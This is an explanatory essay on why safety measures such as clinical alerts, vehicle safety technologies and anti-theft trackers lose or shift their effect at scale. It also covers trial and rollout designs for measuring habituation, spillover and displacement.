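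Too many test alerts would change the behaviour they are meant to measure. If staff see 100 alerts a week and 5 are real, adding 5 realistic tests nearly doubles the share that deserves a response, from 5 to 9.5 per cent. Adding one raises it only to 5.9 per cent. To distinguish a 60 per cent response rate from a 50 per cent one, the hospital needs about 390 test alerts in each period. If 100 clinicians each received one a week, that would take four weeks. Differences between clinicians would raise the number needed.

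Staff can respond to a correct alert without any benefit to the patient. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (2021) randomised 6,030 patients at six hospitals. Kidney injury worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 21.3 per cent of cases with an alert and 20.9 per cent without one. At the two non-teaching hospitals, according to Physician's Weekly, 15.6 per cent of patients with an alert died, compared with 8.6 per cent of those without one. This result comes from a subgroup of 765 patients, but the difference is too large to ignore.

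Evaluations of alerts should use a randomised comparison to measure patient outcomes where possible. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that seven of ten non-randomised studies of kidney alerts found benefits for patients, while three randomised trials were less favourable. In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined 13 studies and found no reduction in deaths, although kidney injury progressed less often with alerts.

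### What to record before rollout

Hospitals do not always collect this evidence. In interviews for the *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, staff said their organisation counted an alert as successful if it fired as designed and gave accurate information. The organisation did not consider acceptance rates or patient outcomes in judging success, and it changed or retired few existing alerts.

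Before rollout, a team should estimate how many alerts each person will see per day by multiplying the number of cases the person handles by the share that will trigger an alert. For a doctor with 20 patients a day, the alert in the worked example would fire 5.2 times a day on the pilot ward, and 3.6 of those alerts would be real. Across the hospital it would fire 2.3 times a day, with only about one real alert every three days. The team must record the predictive value beside the alert count, because the lower count alone looks like an improvement.

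Both figures should come from the population that will get the alert. One way to obtain them is silent deployment, Wang and Baiocchi's term for running the software and recording what it would have shown, while users see nothing. Reviewers then check a random sample of the hidden alerts. If they check 200 and about 16 per cent are correct, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. They should also check some patients who triggered no alert, to estimate how many dangers the software misses.

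The team also needs the total number of alerts from all sources, including older software, monitors and messages, and the predictive value of all those alerts combined. It should record all these figures for the busiest tenth of users as well as for the average user, because an average can hide the people under most pressure. In the study of kidney warnings, 40 of the 584 prescribers who triggered warnings accounted for almost half of them. Those 40 overrode 90.5 per cent of their warnings, compared with an average of 70 per cent among the rest.

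## Estimate what changes once everyone is covered

Evaluators can count alerts and check accuracy before rollout, but some changes occur only when most people have the measure. A signal may stop standing out, thieves may choose different victims, and people may start to rely on everyone else being protected. These changes make up *y*(1, 1) − *y*(1, 0), the part of the effect at scale that a small pilot cannot measure.

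### Daytime lights and the motorcycle's lost advantage

For many years, motorcycles were the only vehicles that ran with their headlamps on in daylight. The lamp made these narrow vehicles easier to see, and drivers could recognise them by it. *The Effects of Motor Vehicle Fleet Daytime Running Lights* (Pierowicz, Gawron and colleagues, 2011) cites a 1985 analysis in which American states that required the lamp had 13 per cent fewer daytime motorcycle crashes than other states. Then Sweden, Canada and later the European Union required daytime running lights on new cars, and riders' organisations objected that a lit headlamp would no longer distinguish motorcycles from cars.

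Cavallo and Pinto, in *Evaluation of Motorcycle Conspicuity in a Car DRL Environment*, tested this with 24 drivers. They showed each driver photographs of busy city junctions for a quarter of a second and asked what road user was there besides the cars. The motorcycles always had their lights on, but the cars' lights were either on or off. Drivers missed 34 per cent of the motorcycles when the car lights were off and 40 per cent when they were on, an increase of nearly a fifth. The car lights also made cyclists and pedestrians harder to detect. Cyclists and pedestrians had no distinctive headlamp to begin with, so some of the effect probably came from the distraction of extra lights.

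Earlier experiments had different results. A British road test found that car lights did not hide motorcycles unless they were very bright, and a Dutch study found that people were slightly better at detecting another road user when a car's lights were on. Cavallo and Pinto think those tasks were too easy because the scenes were simpler or participants had more time to look. *Daytime Running Light (DRL)*, by the German insurers' accident researchers (UDV), describes most previous studies as unreliable, whichever side they support.

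Pierowicz and colleagues measured the gap drivers left when turning across the path of an oncoming motorcycle on real roads in the United States, where 30 to 50 per cent of vehicles had daytime lights, and in Canada, where about 90 per cent did. Drivers did not leave significantly different gaps for motorcycles and cars in either country. But the two sites may have differed in other ways, and the team called its results inconclusive. Car lights probably make motorcycles a little harder to notice in busy traffic, but these studies do not show how many crashes result.

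The lights may also do little to protect the cars that have them. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) reports an American evaluation of crashes from 2000 to 2005 that found a reduction of only 0.1 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Loss of contrast does not explain that result well, because no more than 30 per cent of new vehicles had the lights at the time.

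Some signals still work when they are common. Reflective tape makes heavy trailers visible in the dark, and taping more trailers does not make any of them harder to see. NHTSA expected the tape to prevent 15 to 25 per cent of side and rear impacts in the dark. Its evaluation in 2001, the year the tape became compulsory on older trailers, found a reduction of 29 per cent. Universal use is therefore more likely to weaken a signal that makes one thing stand out from others than one that makes a hidden danger visible.

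### Visible and hidden car trackers

When a measure protects against people who choose their targets, the harm can shift to unprotected targets. LoJack is a radio tracker that starts transmitting only after the owner reports a car stolen, so that searchers can find it. From 2001, Ford fitted LoJack free to certain models in four Mexican states. Its dealers advertised which models had it, so thieves knew which cars to avoid.

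In *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) used insurers' records to estimate how the programme changed thefts in four groups of cars. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Cars | Thefts a year before | Change | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected models in LoJack states | 247 | −119 | −123 to −115 |
| Same models in other states | 42 | +22 | +12 to +32 |
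| Other models in LoJack states | 3,873 | −298 | −761 to +165 |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 | −54 to +138 |

Thefts of protected cars fell by 48 per cent. Thefts of the same models in other states rose by 52 per cent, which cancelled 18 per cent of the reduction. In the nearest third of those states, the rise was 156 per cent. This suggests many thieves were supplying parts for particular models and went elsewhere to find them.

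Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear evidence that thieves switched to other models, but all 119 thefts could have moved to either of the last two groups in the table without causing a statistically detectable increase. The 18 per cent therefore includes only the displacement that could be detected, and the total may be larger.

Displacement also makes a pilot a poor guide to full coverage. A thief who avoids a visibly protected car can take an unprotected one while any remain. Once every car has a tracker, some thieves may give up, but others may return to cars they used to avoid. Each protected car could then be at greater risk of theft than those in the pilot were.

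In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car showed that it had a LoJack tracker, so the tracker made stealing any car riskier but did not make a protected car less likely to be stolen than the car next to it. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that LoJack's arrival was associated with a sharp fall in car theft in central cities and a smaller fall in the rest of the state. They estimated that the people who bought it received less than a tenth of the benefit.

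*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that after LoJack was introduced, car theft fell by 50 per cent in Boston, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles and Long Beach. These raw figures include the effects of anything else that changed in the same years.

### What a comparison with unprotected people misses

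During or after a rollout, analysts often compare people who have the measure with people who do not. At a saturation of *s*, that comparison gives *y*(1, *s*) − *y*(0, *s*), which is only one part of the effect at scale:

*y*(1, 1) − *y*(0, 0) = [*y*(1, *s*) − *y*(0, *s*)] + [*y*(0, *s*) − *y*(0, 0)] + [*y*(1, 1) − *y*(1, *s*)].

The comparison leaves out *y*(0, *s*) − *y*(0, 0), the spillover so far on people without the measure. It also leaves out *y*(1, 1) − *y*(1, *s*), the further change for protected people once everyone is covered.

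For the hidden tracker, the comparison gives an effect of about zero, because thieves take protected and unprotected cars alike. The tracker's whole benefit is in the terms the comparison leaves out, so a small pilot that compared the two groups would have made the tracker look useless at preventing theft.

For the visible tracker, the same comparison exaggerates the benefit. The risk of theft fell to 0.52 of its earlier level for protected cars and rose to 1.52 for the same models in other states. An analyst who assumed that the second group showed what would have happened without LoJack would calculate

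1 − 0.52 / 1.52 = 0.66,

or a 66 per cent reduction instead of 48. Across the two groups combined, thefts fell from 289 to 192 a year, or by 34 per cent.

Gonzalez-Navarro avoided this error by comparing each group of cars with its own past, after allowing for trends in each state. The comparison is valid only if nothing else altered theft when the programme began. As a check, Gonzalez-Navarro also used the most distant states as the comparison, assuming that displacement did not reach them. This gave a slightly smaller reduction in thefts of protected cars, 43 per cent, and the same amount of displacement.

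Spillover may also distort estimates for automatic emergency braking. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the American government, found that cars with the system ran into the car in front 49 per cent less often. Like the brake lamp studies, it used another kind of crash to measure exposure. It counted crashes in which another vehicle hit the same cars from behind, and assumed that emergency braking did not affect those crashes.

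But a car that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind more often. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, or IIHS, found that cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking hit other cars 50 per cent less often but were themselves hit 20 per cent more often. If the braking caused that increase, the PARTS figure should be

1 − 0.51 × 1.20 = 0.39,

or 39 per cent. The correction is uncertain, because IIHS also found that cars with only a warning, or only low-speed braking, were hit 12 to 13 per cent less often. Differences in where or how far people drove may explain part of these results. PARTS also cites research with mileage data that supports its method.

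Any extra danger to the car behind should shrink as coverage rises, because that car will be more likely to brake automatically too. Red-light cameras prevent side-on crashes but create a similar danger, because some drivers stop abruptly and are hit from behind. IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025) reports that the spread of emergency braking will reduce this side effect. The cameras would then do more good overall than in their early trials.

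High coverage also leaves few unprotected cars for comparison. Newer cars tend to have fewer crashes for other reasons, so PARTS subtracted an estimate of that advantage for model years 2020 onwards. As unprotected cars disappear, the result depends more on such corrections.

### The Munich taxis and anti-lock brakes

People may also take more risks because they feel protected. A small trial can detect this if participants know they have the measure and use it long enough to change their habits, but it cannot show how everyone else will behave once they expect all cars to be protected.

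Anti-lock braking systems release and reapply the brakes many times a second to keep the wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer. In track tests, they shortened stopping distances on most surfaces, especially wet ones, but not on gravel. One analysis of crash records predicted that fitting them to every German car would prevent 10 to 15 per cent of severe crashes.

Aschenbrenner and Biehl, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with and without anti-lock brakes. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. The psychologist Gerald Wilde, who made the study well known, counted 747 accidents in the first three years. The accident rate was slightly higher with anti-lock brakes, but not statistically significantly so. Drivers with the brakes also took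 corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers might cancel out the benefit, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

The trial's accident data could rule out a large benefit but not a modest one. If the 747 accidents were split about equally between the two groups, chance alone could move the ratio of their accident rates by about 14 per cent either way.

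Kahane summarises later American results, based on crashes from 1995 to 2007. The table shows percentage changes in crashes due to anti-lock brakes, with asterisks marking statistically significant changes.

| Type of crash | Cars, all crashes | Cars, fatal | Light trucks, all crashes | Light trucks, fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | −6* | −1 | −8* | +1 |
| Driver at fault in a collision with another vehicle | −17* | −4 | −20* | +1 |
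| Vehicle ran off the road | +1 | +9* | −11 | +6 |
| Vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist | not given | −13* | not given | −14* |

A 6 per cent reduction is within the Munich trial's margin of error, so the two sets of results are compatible. Anti-lock brakes prevented many ordinary collisions but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes, partly because more cars ran off the road.

NHTSA first noticed the increase in run-off-road crashes in 1994. Drivers who trusted their brakes may have taken bends too fast, or drivers who did not understand the system may have eased off the pedal when it vibrated. Confusion should fade with experience and public advice, but overconfidence could persist or grow. In the later data, the increase had almost vanished for crashes of all severities combined, as expected if confusion was the cause. The 9 per cent increase in fatal crashes remained, so overconfidence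 may also have played a part.

A third possibility is that some people could not use the brakes properly. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found more accidents among older drivers of cars with anti-lock brakes, even when they knew how the system worked. One suggested reason was that younger men are physically better able to brake hard.

Adaptation can also help. Light trucks with an early system that worked only on the rear wheels hit 15 per cent fewer pedestrians and cyclists, although it barely shortened their stopping distance. Kahane suggests that drivers braked harder because they were less afraid of skidding. But if they did, collisions with other vehicles should also have fallen, and they did not.

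### How fully do people compensate?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers respond to safer cars by taking more risks. In Peltzman's analysis, American safety rules saved the lives of people inside cars, but extra pedestrian deaths cancelled out the gain. Wilde proposed that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they reach it. If so, better brakes cannot reduce accidents for long, because only a change in how much risk people accept can do that. The Munich study tested this prediction.

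The amount of compensation can be expressed as a number, *f*:

actual effect = engineering effect × (1 + *f*).

If behaviour does not change, *f* is 0. A value of −0.5 means people's reactions cancel half the benefit, and −1 means they cancel all of it. The measure does harm if *f* is below −1, and people's reactions add to the benefit if *f* is above 0. Wilde's theory predicts −1 for better brakes.

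The long-term record fits poorly with full compensation. According to Kahane, deaths among American car and light-truck occupants fell by 81 per cent per mile travelled between 1960 and 2012. Total occupant deaths also fell, from 28,183 to 21,696, while the population grew by almost three-quarters. The risk per person therefore fell too, which would not have happened if people had fully offset the safety gains by driving more, as a defender of Wilde might argue. Vehicle technology was only one of several causes of the decline, though, and some of the others may have changed how much risk people accept.

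Individual technologies provide a better test. If drivers who feel safer endanger pedestrians, as Peltzman argued, cars with better brakes should hit more pedestrians. Cars with anti-lock brakes had 13 per cent fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. Electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, had no significant effect on such collisions but greatly reduced other fatal crashes. These results count strongly against the idea that riskier driving cancels the whole benefit of a safety technology. They don't count against it cancelling part of the benefit, because nobody measured how much the technologies would have helped if drivers had not changed their behaviour.

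Matthes (2010) found in German accident data that both technologies even reduced the damage in accidents that other drivers caused.

### Do automatic measures hold their effect better?

Stability control compares where the driver is steering with where the car is actually going. If the car starts to slide, the system brakes individual wheels and may reduce engine power. Unlike anti-lock brakes, which work only when the driver presses the pedal, it can act without the driver doing anything. Drivers may rarely notice it, which gives them less reason to rely on it.

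Stability control's effect on rollovers held as it spread from luxury models to ordinary vehicles. NHTSA's 2007 evaluation found that it reduced rollovers by 64 per cent for both cars and light trucks, and the 2011 evaluation found reductions of 72 per cent for cars and 64 per cent for light trucks. For fatal rollovers, the 2014 estimates were 60 per cent for cars and 74 per cent for light trucks. The evidence for other crashes is less consistent. The 2007 evaluation found that stability control reduced cars' other run-off-road crashes by 45 per cent, but the 2011 evaluation, which used different data, found no significant effect on cars' other single-vehicle crashes.

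These studies compare vehicles with and without stability control, so they could miss spillover effects on other vehicles. That matters less here because most rollovers and run-off-road crashes involve only one vehicle, so whether other drivers have the system makes little difference.

Systems that act automatically also tend to have larger effects than warnings. *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, by Aukema, Berman and colleagues, found that a collision warning alone reduced front-to-rear crashes by 16 per cent, while a warning with automatic braking reduced them by 49 per cent. IIHS found reductions of 27 and 50 per cent respectively. PARTS found no significant reduction in road-departure crashes from a lane warning alone, but a 5 per cent reduction when the system could also steer the car back.

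But a larger effect is not necessarily a more lasting one. To test whether automatic measures hold up better, we need an earlier and a later figure for each measure:

| Measure | What the driver must do | Earlier figure (%) | Later figure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third brake lamp | See it and brake | 35 in trials | 4.3 |
| Reflective trailer tape | See the trailer and avoid it | 15 to 25 forecast | 29 |
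| Anti-lock brakes, cars | Brake hard and steer | 10 to 15 forecast for severe crashes | 1 for fatal crashes, 6 for all |
| Stability control, car rollovers | Nothing extra | 64 in 2007 | 72 in 2011 |
| Automatic emergency braking | Nothing extra | 46 for 2015–17 models | 52 for 2021–23 models |

The pattern partly supports the hypothesis. Neither automatic system lost effect, while the brake lamp lost most of its effect and anti-lock brakes appear to have fallen short of expectations. But the comparison is rough, because some of the earlier figures are forecasts and the anti-lock figures cover different countries and types of crashes. The increase for emergency braking probably reflects better technology in newer cars, so it does not show that any one version kept its effect as drivers got used to it.

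Reflective tape is a clear exception among the signals, and so are amber rear turn signals. Amber signals had been common on American roads for decades, yet Kahane reports that they reduced rear impacts on turning vehicles by 5.3 per cent compared with red ones. The colour helps a following driver tell turning from braking, which remains useful however familiar the colour becomes.

A warning can also remain effective if, like a tyre-pressure warning, it is rare and stays on until someone deals with the problem. In a 2011 survey, cars and light trucks from model years 2004 to 2007 were 56 per cent less likely to have a badly underinflated tyre if they had sensors in the tyres. The benefit was smaller in the oldest vehicles, possibly because their sensor batteries had died.

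People can switch off automatic systems. Earlier research cited by PARTS found that drivers use lane-keeping systems less than other assistance features. Crash data do not show whether a system was on, so the 5 per cent reduction may partly depend on how many drivers had disabled it. A forecast for an automatic measure should therefore account for the share of people who will keep it on.

### Setting a range before rollout

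A team can estimate each change the pilot missed separately, then combine the estimates into a range for the measure's effect at full coverage. To test a signal, it can run an experiment like Cavallo and Pinto's with the signal on none, a quarter, half and then all of the items in a scene. To estimate adaptation, it can randomly assign the measure and record risky behaviour, such as how closely drivers follow the car in front, for long enough to see habits change. To estimate displacement, it can compare harm among nearby people without the measure with harm among people too far away for displaced harm to reach.

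Suppose a pilot warning prevents 40 injuries per 10,000 people. Experiments suggest that it will lose 10 to 20 per cent of its effect when every product carries it. Observation suggests that adaptation after the pilot will cancel between none and 30 per cent of what remains. The effect at scale would then be between

40 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 22 and 40 × 0.9 × 1 = 36

injuries prevented per 10,000, a remaining share of 56 to 90 per cent. The team should count only adaptation that the pilot result does not already include, or it will subtract the same loss twice. The calculation also assumes that the two losses are independent and that no harm moves elsewhere. Only a trial that varies saturation can check those assumptions directly.

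## Design trials and rollouts that reveal the decline

A pilot that ends after eight weeks and reports a single average can miss a decline that has already begun. With the same budget, organisers can learn far more by varying when people start, when they stop and how many of their neighbours have the measure. They can vary a rollout in the same way, so that some comparison remains when nearly everyone has the measure.

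### Four effects of repeated exposure

For people who receive an algorithm's advice, Wang and Baiocchi add a skilling effect to the immediate and habituation effects described earlier. They call the full effect the global effect. Each of these four effects is a comparison, on the same date, between people with different histories.

| Effect | Who is compared |
|---|---|
| Global | People who have had the advice all along, and people who have never had it |
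| Immediate | People who get it for the first time today, and people who have never had it |
| Habituation | People who have had it all along, and people who get it for the first time today |
| Skilling | People who had it until today and have just lost it, and people who have never had it |

It follows that

global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect.

Suppose an alert raises the share of correct decisions by 10 percentage points among doctors who see it for the first time, but by 4 points among doctors who have had it for a year. The immediate effect is +10 and the global effect is +4, so the habituation effect is −6. Because the alert works well at first, retraining doctors or showing it only for the decisions where it helps most might recover some of the loss. An evaluator who knew only the global effect might conclude that the alert was weak and drop it.

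"Habituation" is much broader here than in psychology. It covers any change that comes with exposure, including fading novelty, alert fatigue, skill gained through practice and growing trust. Trust can also reduce the effect if doctors start to accept wrong advice. An effect of −6 could come from doctors who ignore the alert or from doctors who obey it blindly, and those problems need opposite remedies. Wang and Baiocchi suggest follow-up interviews to find out which it is. Evaluators can also look separately at cases where the alert was wrong, because blind obedience causes extra errors there and ignoring the alert does not.

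The skilling effect matters when software fails or a hospital withdraws it. If the effect is negative, doctors are worse at deciding alone than they would be if they had never had the alert.

Comparing people on the same date also separates exposure from everything else that changes over the year. Suppose the alert's immediate effect was +12 at launch and is now +10, while the global effect is now +4. The alert has lost 8 points since launch, and 6 of them are due to exposure. The other 2 were lost for first-time users too, perhaps because the mix of patients has changed.

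### Staggered starts and stops

Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all four effects with a trial they call a stepped double wedge. The organisers randomly assign people to have the advice throughout, never have it, start it at different dates, or have it from the beginning and stop at different dates. In any month, the new starters are the first-time users, and the new stoppers show the skilling effect. People who have not started yet count as never having the advice, and people who have not stopped yet count as having it throughout.

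A trial with ten periods needs 20 such groups. The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 89 decision-makers, which is four or five per group if split evenly. That may be one reason only 51 of the 274 trials dealt with changing behaviour. The median participant made 28 decisions, while warning A in the earlier example took about 150 exposures to get close to its floor. A team that has few participants, or wants only the global effect, does better with two groups, one that always has the advice and one that never does.

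In a safety trial with random stopping dates in the Indian state of Rajasthan, Banerjee and three colleagues assigned 123 police stations to run drink-driving checkpoints one, two or three nights a week, and 60 others to carry on as usual. Some stations always used the best site, and others picked one of three sites at random each night. Checkpoints at changing sites cut night accidents by 17 per cent and night deaths by 25 per cent, while those at fixed sites had no significant effect (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019, *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*).

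The variation in frequency and stopping dates helps explain why. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by a network of economists who run randomised trials, reports that police at fixed sites caught fewer drunk drivers per night when they ran checkpoints more often, which suggests that drivers learned to take another road. After the last checkpoint, the programme's effect disappeared over about 91 days. A trial that counted only night accidents would have missed the rise of nearly 10 per cent in daytime accidents around the rotating checkpoints, which probably happened because some people drank earlier in the day.

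### Why randomising single decisions gives a biased answer

In 52 of the 274 trials, the organisers randomised each decision separately, so a doctor might see the alert for one patient and not for the next. This is convenient because each doctor serves as their own comparison. But a doctor who sees the alert for half their patients gets only half the exposure of full deployment.

Take the alert with an immediate effect of +10 and a habituation effect of −6. If habituation is proportional to exposure, a long trial that shows the alert for half of the patients will find

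10 − 0.5 × 6 = +7,

although full deployment would deliver +4. If the trial shows the alert for one patient in ten, it will find +9.4. The same rule holds in all three of Wang and Baiocchi's mathematical models of changing behaviour, which cover growing over-reliance, alert fatigue and gradually improving judgement. The models assume that exposure doesn't alter the decisions people make without the alert. If doctors also apply what they have learned to those patients, the comparison group changes too, and the error could go in either direction.

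A biased estimate can be closer to the truth than an unbiased one with a wide margin of error. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of alert fatigue, randomising single decisions estimated the global effect more accurately than the staggered design in nearly every case. The staggered design did better only with the strongest carry-over they tested and at least about 5,800 decision-makers. But without further assumptions, randomising single decisions cannot show how much of the effect has been lost to exposure, which is a more basic fault for anyone forecasting a decline.

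### How Google measured what users had learned

Online services can use much larger samples. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google studied "ads blindness", the tendency of people who have seen many poor advertisements to stop clicking on them. Running a long test and watching whether the gap between the two groups changed did not work, because the gap also moved with the seasons and with other changes to the site, which could hide the slow effect of users learning to ignore ads.

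Google's solution was to show both groups the same page after the test, so any difference in clicks had to come from what they had seen in the preceding months. A company could test warnings the same way by showing one group many and another few for three months, then giving both the same warnings and comparing their responses. The drawback is that the company learns the result only at the end.

To follow learning as it happened, Google also showed the new version to a newly drawn group of users each day, for that day only. They came from a pool that normally saw the old version. Comparing them with users who had seen the new version for weeks gives something close to Wang and Baiocchi's habituation effect. The pool has to be large so that few people are drawn twice. If a service drew 1,000 people a day from a pool of a million, the average member would have had only 0.09 days of exposure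 after 90 days.

A Google team tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. After each change, users' willingness to click rose or fell with the quality of the advertisements they had been seeing, then settled at a new level. This happened at roughly the same rate for all ten changes. Short tests had favoured showing more advertisements, but the long-term results led Google to cut the number on phones by about half over two years, which benefited both users and the business.

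If warnings work the same way, accurate ones could make people more attentive over time. But the comparison is loose, because ignoring an advertisement is harmless. Hohnhold and colleagues also found that the effects of changing the page's design were much harder to predict than the effects of advertisement quality, and many changes to warnings are design changes.

*Novelty and Primacy* (2021), from Microsoft, offers an easier method that needs no daily group and estimates learning from how the effect changes during an ordinary test. In one msn.com test, a button for the Mail app replaced one for Outlook.com, and the difference in clicks shrank rapidly day by day. Microsoft ended the test early to avoid annoying users. The method suits rapid changes like that one, but Google's experience suggests caution when learning is slow and other things are also changing.

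All these designs assume that people do not affect one another, but in a hospital they often do. Doctors tell colleagues whether an alert is any good, and alerts that send more patients to intensive care leave fewer beds for everyone else. Wang and Baiocchi therefore propose assigning whole hospitals, instead of individual doctors, to the different schedules.

### Trials that vary the share of people covered

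A saturation trial has two stages of randomisation. The organisers first randomly assign each town, school or network a share of people who will get the measure, and then randomly choose those people. They can then compare protected people in high-coverage towns with protected people in low-coverage towns, and unprotected people in covered towns with people in towns that have no programme.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, ran such a trial of intensive job counselling for young French graduates. They offered it to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of eligible job seekers in each of 235 local labour markets. After eight months, graduates with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than graduates in the same places without one, according to a summary by J-PAL. But the graduates without an offer were 2.1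 points less likely to have one than graduates in places with no programme. In the notation used earlier, with a positive number now meaning a better result,

[*y*(1, *s*) − *y*(0, *s*)] + [*y*(0, *s*) − *y*(0, 0)] = 2.5 − 2.1 = 0.4.

An ordinary trial would have shown the 2.5-point gain but not that most of it came from displacing other job seekers. After 12 months, even that gain had disappeared. If the organisers had checked only once, at eight months, they would have found the displacement but not that the gain was temporary.

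Getting this information requires a larger sample. *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) calculates the precision of several designs for 100 groups of 10 people, when a tenth of the variation in outcomes lies between groups. The table gives standard errors in standard deviations of the outcome. The last column shows the squared ratio of each standard error to the one in the top row.

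| Coverage in each group (%) | What the trial estimates | Standard error | Sample for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 100 | Effect at scale | 0.087 | 1 |
| 0 or 50 | Effect on protected people at half coverage | 0.097 | 1.2 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 | Average effect on protected people | 0.113 | 1.7 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 | Change for protected people as coverage goes from none to full | 0.240 | 7.6 |

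The bottom row is *y*(1, 1) − *y*(1, 0), which a small pilot cannot measure. The calculation assumes that this quantity changes linearly with coverage. Estimating it as precisely as the effect at scale would take nearly eight times as many groups. A team on a modest budget should therefore cover some towns completely and others not at all. This design measures the effect at scale directly, but not how much of that effect is due to spillover.

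Newer designs may measure spillover more efficiently. *Robust Signal Maximization in Spillover Experiments* (2026) reworks a trial of cash payments that covered a third of the villages in some groups of villages and two-thirds in others. Its method increased the effective sample for measuring spillover by 100 to 250 per cent, but made the estimate of the direct effect somewhat less precise. In *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, Liu and Shaikh (2026) develop tests that can check whether spillover exceeds some tolerable amount, even with few groups.

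None of these designs works well if effects cross the boundaries between groups. Some car thieves in Mexico moved to other states when LoJack arrived, so a trial that randomised neighbouring towns would have missed part of the displacement. Users of an online service may have friends everywhere, which makes it hard to divide them into separate groups.

### Rolling out in random order

Few organisations can introduce a new measure at every site on the same day. If they randomise the order in which sites start, the sites still waiting serve as a comparison for those that have started. Statisticians call this a stepped wedge trial. It suits measures that are hard to remove, and *The batched stepped wedge design* notes that it may need fewer sites than a standard trial that randomises whole sites.

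The usual analysis assumes that a measure has its full effect at once and keeps it. *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials* warns that this can give severely misleading results when the effect changes with exposure. Suppose a measure prevents 10 injuries per 10,000 people in its first month at a site and 4 in its second. Two otherwise identical towns start a month apart:

| Injuries prevented | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
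|---|---|---|---|
| Town A, starts in month 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Town B, starts in month 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Town A's lead over town B in injuries prevented is 0 in month 1, 10 in month 2 and −6 in month 3. Neither town has the measure in month 1 and both have it in month 3, so an analysis that assumes a constant effect treats the average gap in those two months, −3, as a permanent difference between the towns. It then estimates that the measure prevented 10 − (−3) = 13 injuries, more than it prevented in either town in any month. If the effect had grown from 4 to 10 instead of fading from 10 to 4, the same analysis would have found an effect of 1. A standard analysis can therefore overstate the effect of a fading measure and understate the effect of an improving one.

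The remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each length of exposure. *Sample Size Calculations for Stepped Wedge Designs* shows how to plan for this. It notes that the team must choose which effect it wants, such as the average over the first year or the effect at the end, because the choice strongly influences the sample size needed. The effect at the longest exposure matters most for forecasting long-run benefit. It is also the hardest to estimate, because only the earliest sites reach it, and by then few sites are still unexposed and available for comparison, with none left once the last site has started.

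### Keeping a holdback

A holdback solves that problem by leaving a small random group without the measure. Suppose a product has 10 million users, of whom 100 in 10,000 would be injured each year without a warning. The forecast is that the warning prevents 40 of those injuries, and the company wants to know if it really prevents only 20. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that shortfall within a year, the holdback needs about

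2.8² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002² ≈ 19,400 people,

or 0.2 per cent of users. Here 0.01 is the injury rate without the warning, 0.002 is the shortfall and 2.8 is the usual multiplier for 80 per cent power.

In a holdback experiment, Facebook gave a random group of users fewer of the filters that demote low-quality content such as clickbait. After one month, these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts and other items. After two years, they were less active, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. The experiment measured activity rather than harm, but anyone who judged the filters after a month would have overestimated their cost to the business.

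Such reversals seem to be rare. Netflix found that two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months in 95 per cent of 200 tests. The size of an effect is less stable than its direction. When Pinterest added notification badges, daily use rose by 7 per cent at first but only 2.5 per cent in the long run. A company deciding whether to add a popular feature may need to know only the direction of its effect, but anyone comparing a safety measure's benefit with its cost needs to know the size. The evidence is also selective, because platforms usually end tests with very large effects early and reserve long holdbacks for their most important changes.

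Holdbacks have practical weaknesses. Engineers must maintain the old version while the new one keeps changing, so after two years the comparison covers a series of updates. The user base also changes, so the company should keep assigning a share of new users to the holdback. If the people in the holdback are surrounded by protected people, spillover can affect them too, as it did with the hidden LoJack trackers, and the comparison misses that effect. Where spillover is likely, the company needs to hold back whole towns or regions.

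*SQR* (2018), from LinkedIn, reports that most long-term holdbacks there ended without anyone learning anything. It recommends them only to answer a clear question, such as whether a large early effect included in the financial forecast will last.

### Deciding in advance when to act

Before rollout, a team should decide when to measure the effect, based on exposure as well as the calendar, for instance after 10, 50 and 150 warnings per person. It should also write down what result would lead it to redesign or withdraw the measure. Otherwise, the people who built the measure can dismiss each disappointing result as temporary.

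Redesigning a measure makes sense when its effect falls well below the forecast, but withdrawing it makes sense only when it no longer justifies its cost. The third brake lamp lost seven-eighths of its trial effect, yet it would have paid for itself at an effect of 1.4 per cent. Withdrawing any measure that lost half its pilot effect would therefore have removed a worthwhile device. For the warning in the last example, the rule might require a redesign below 30 injuries prevented per 10,000 and withdrawal below 10.

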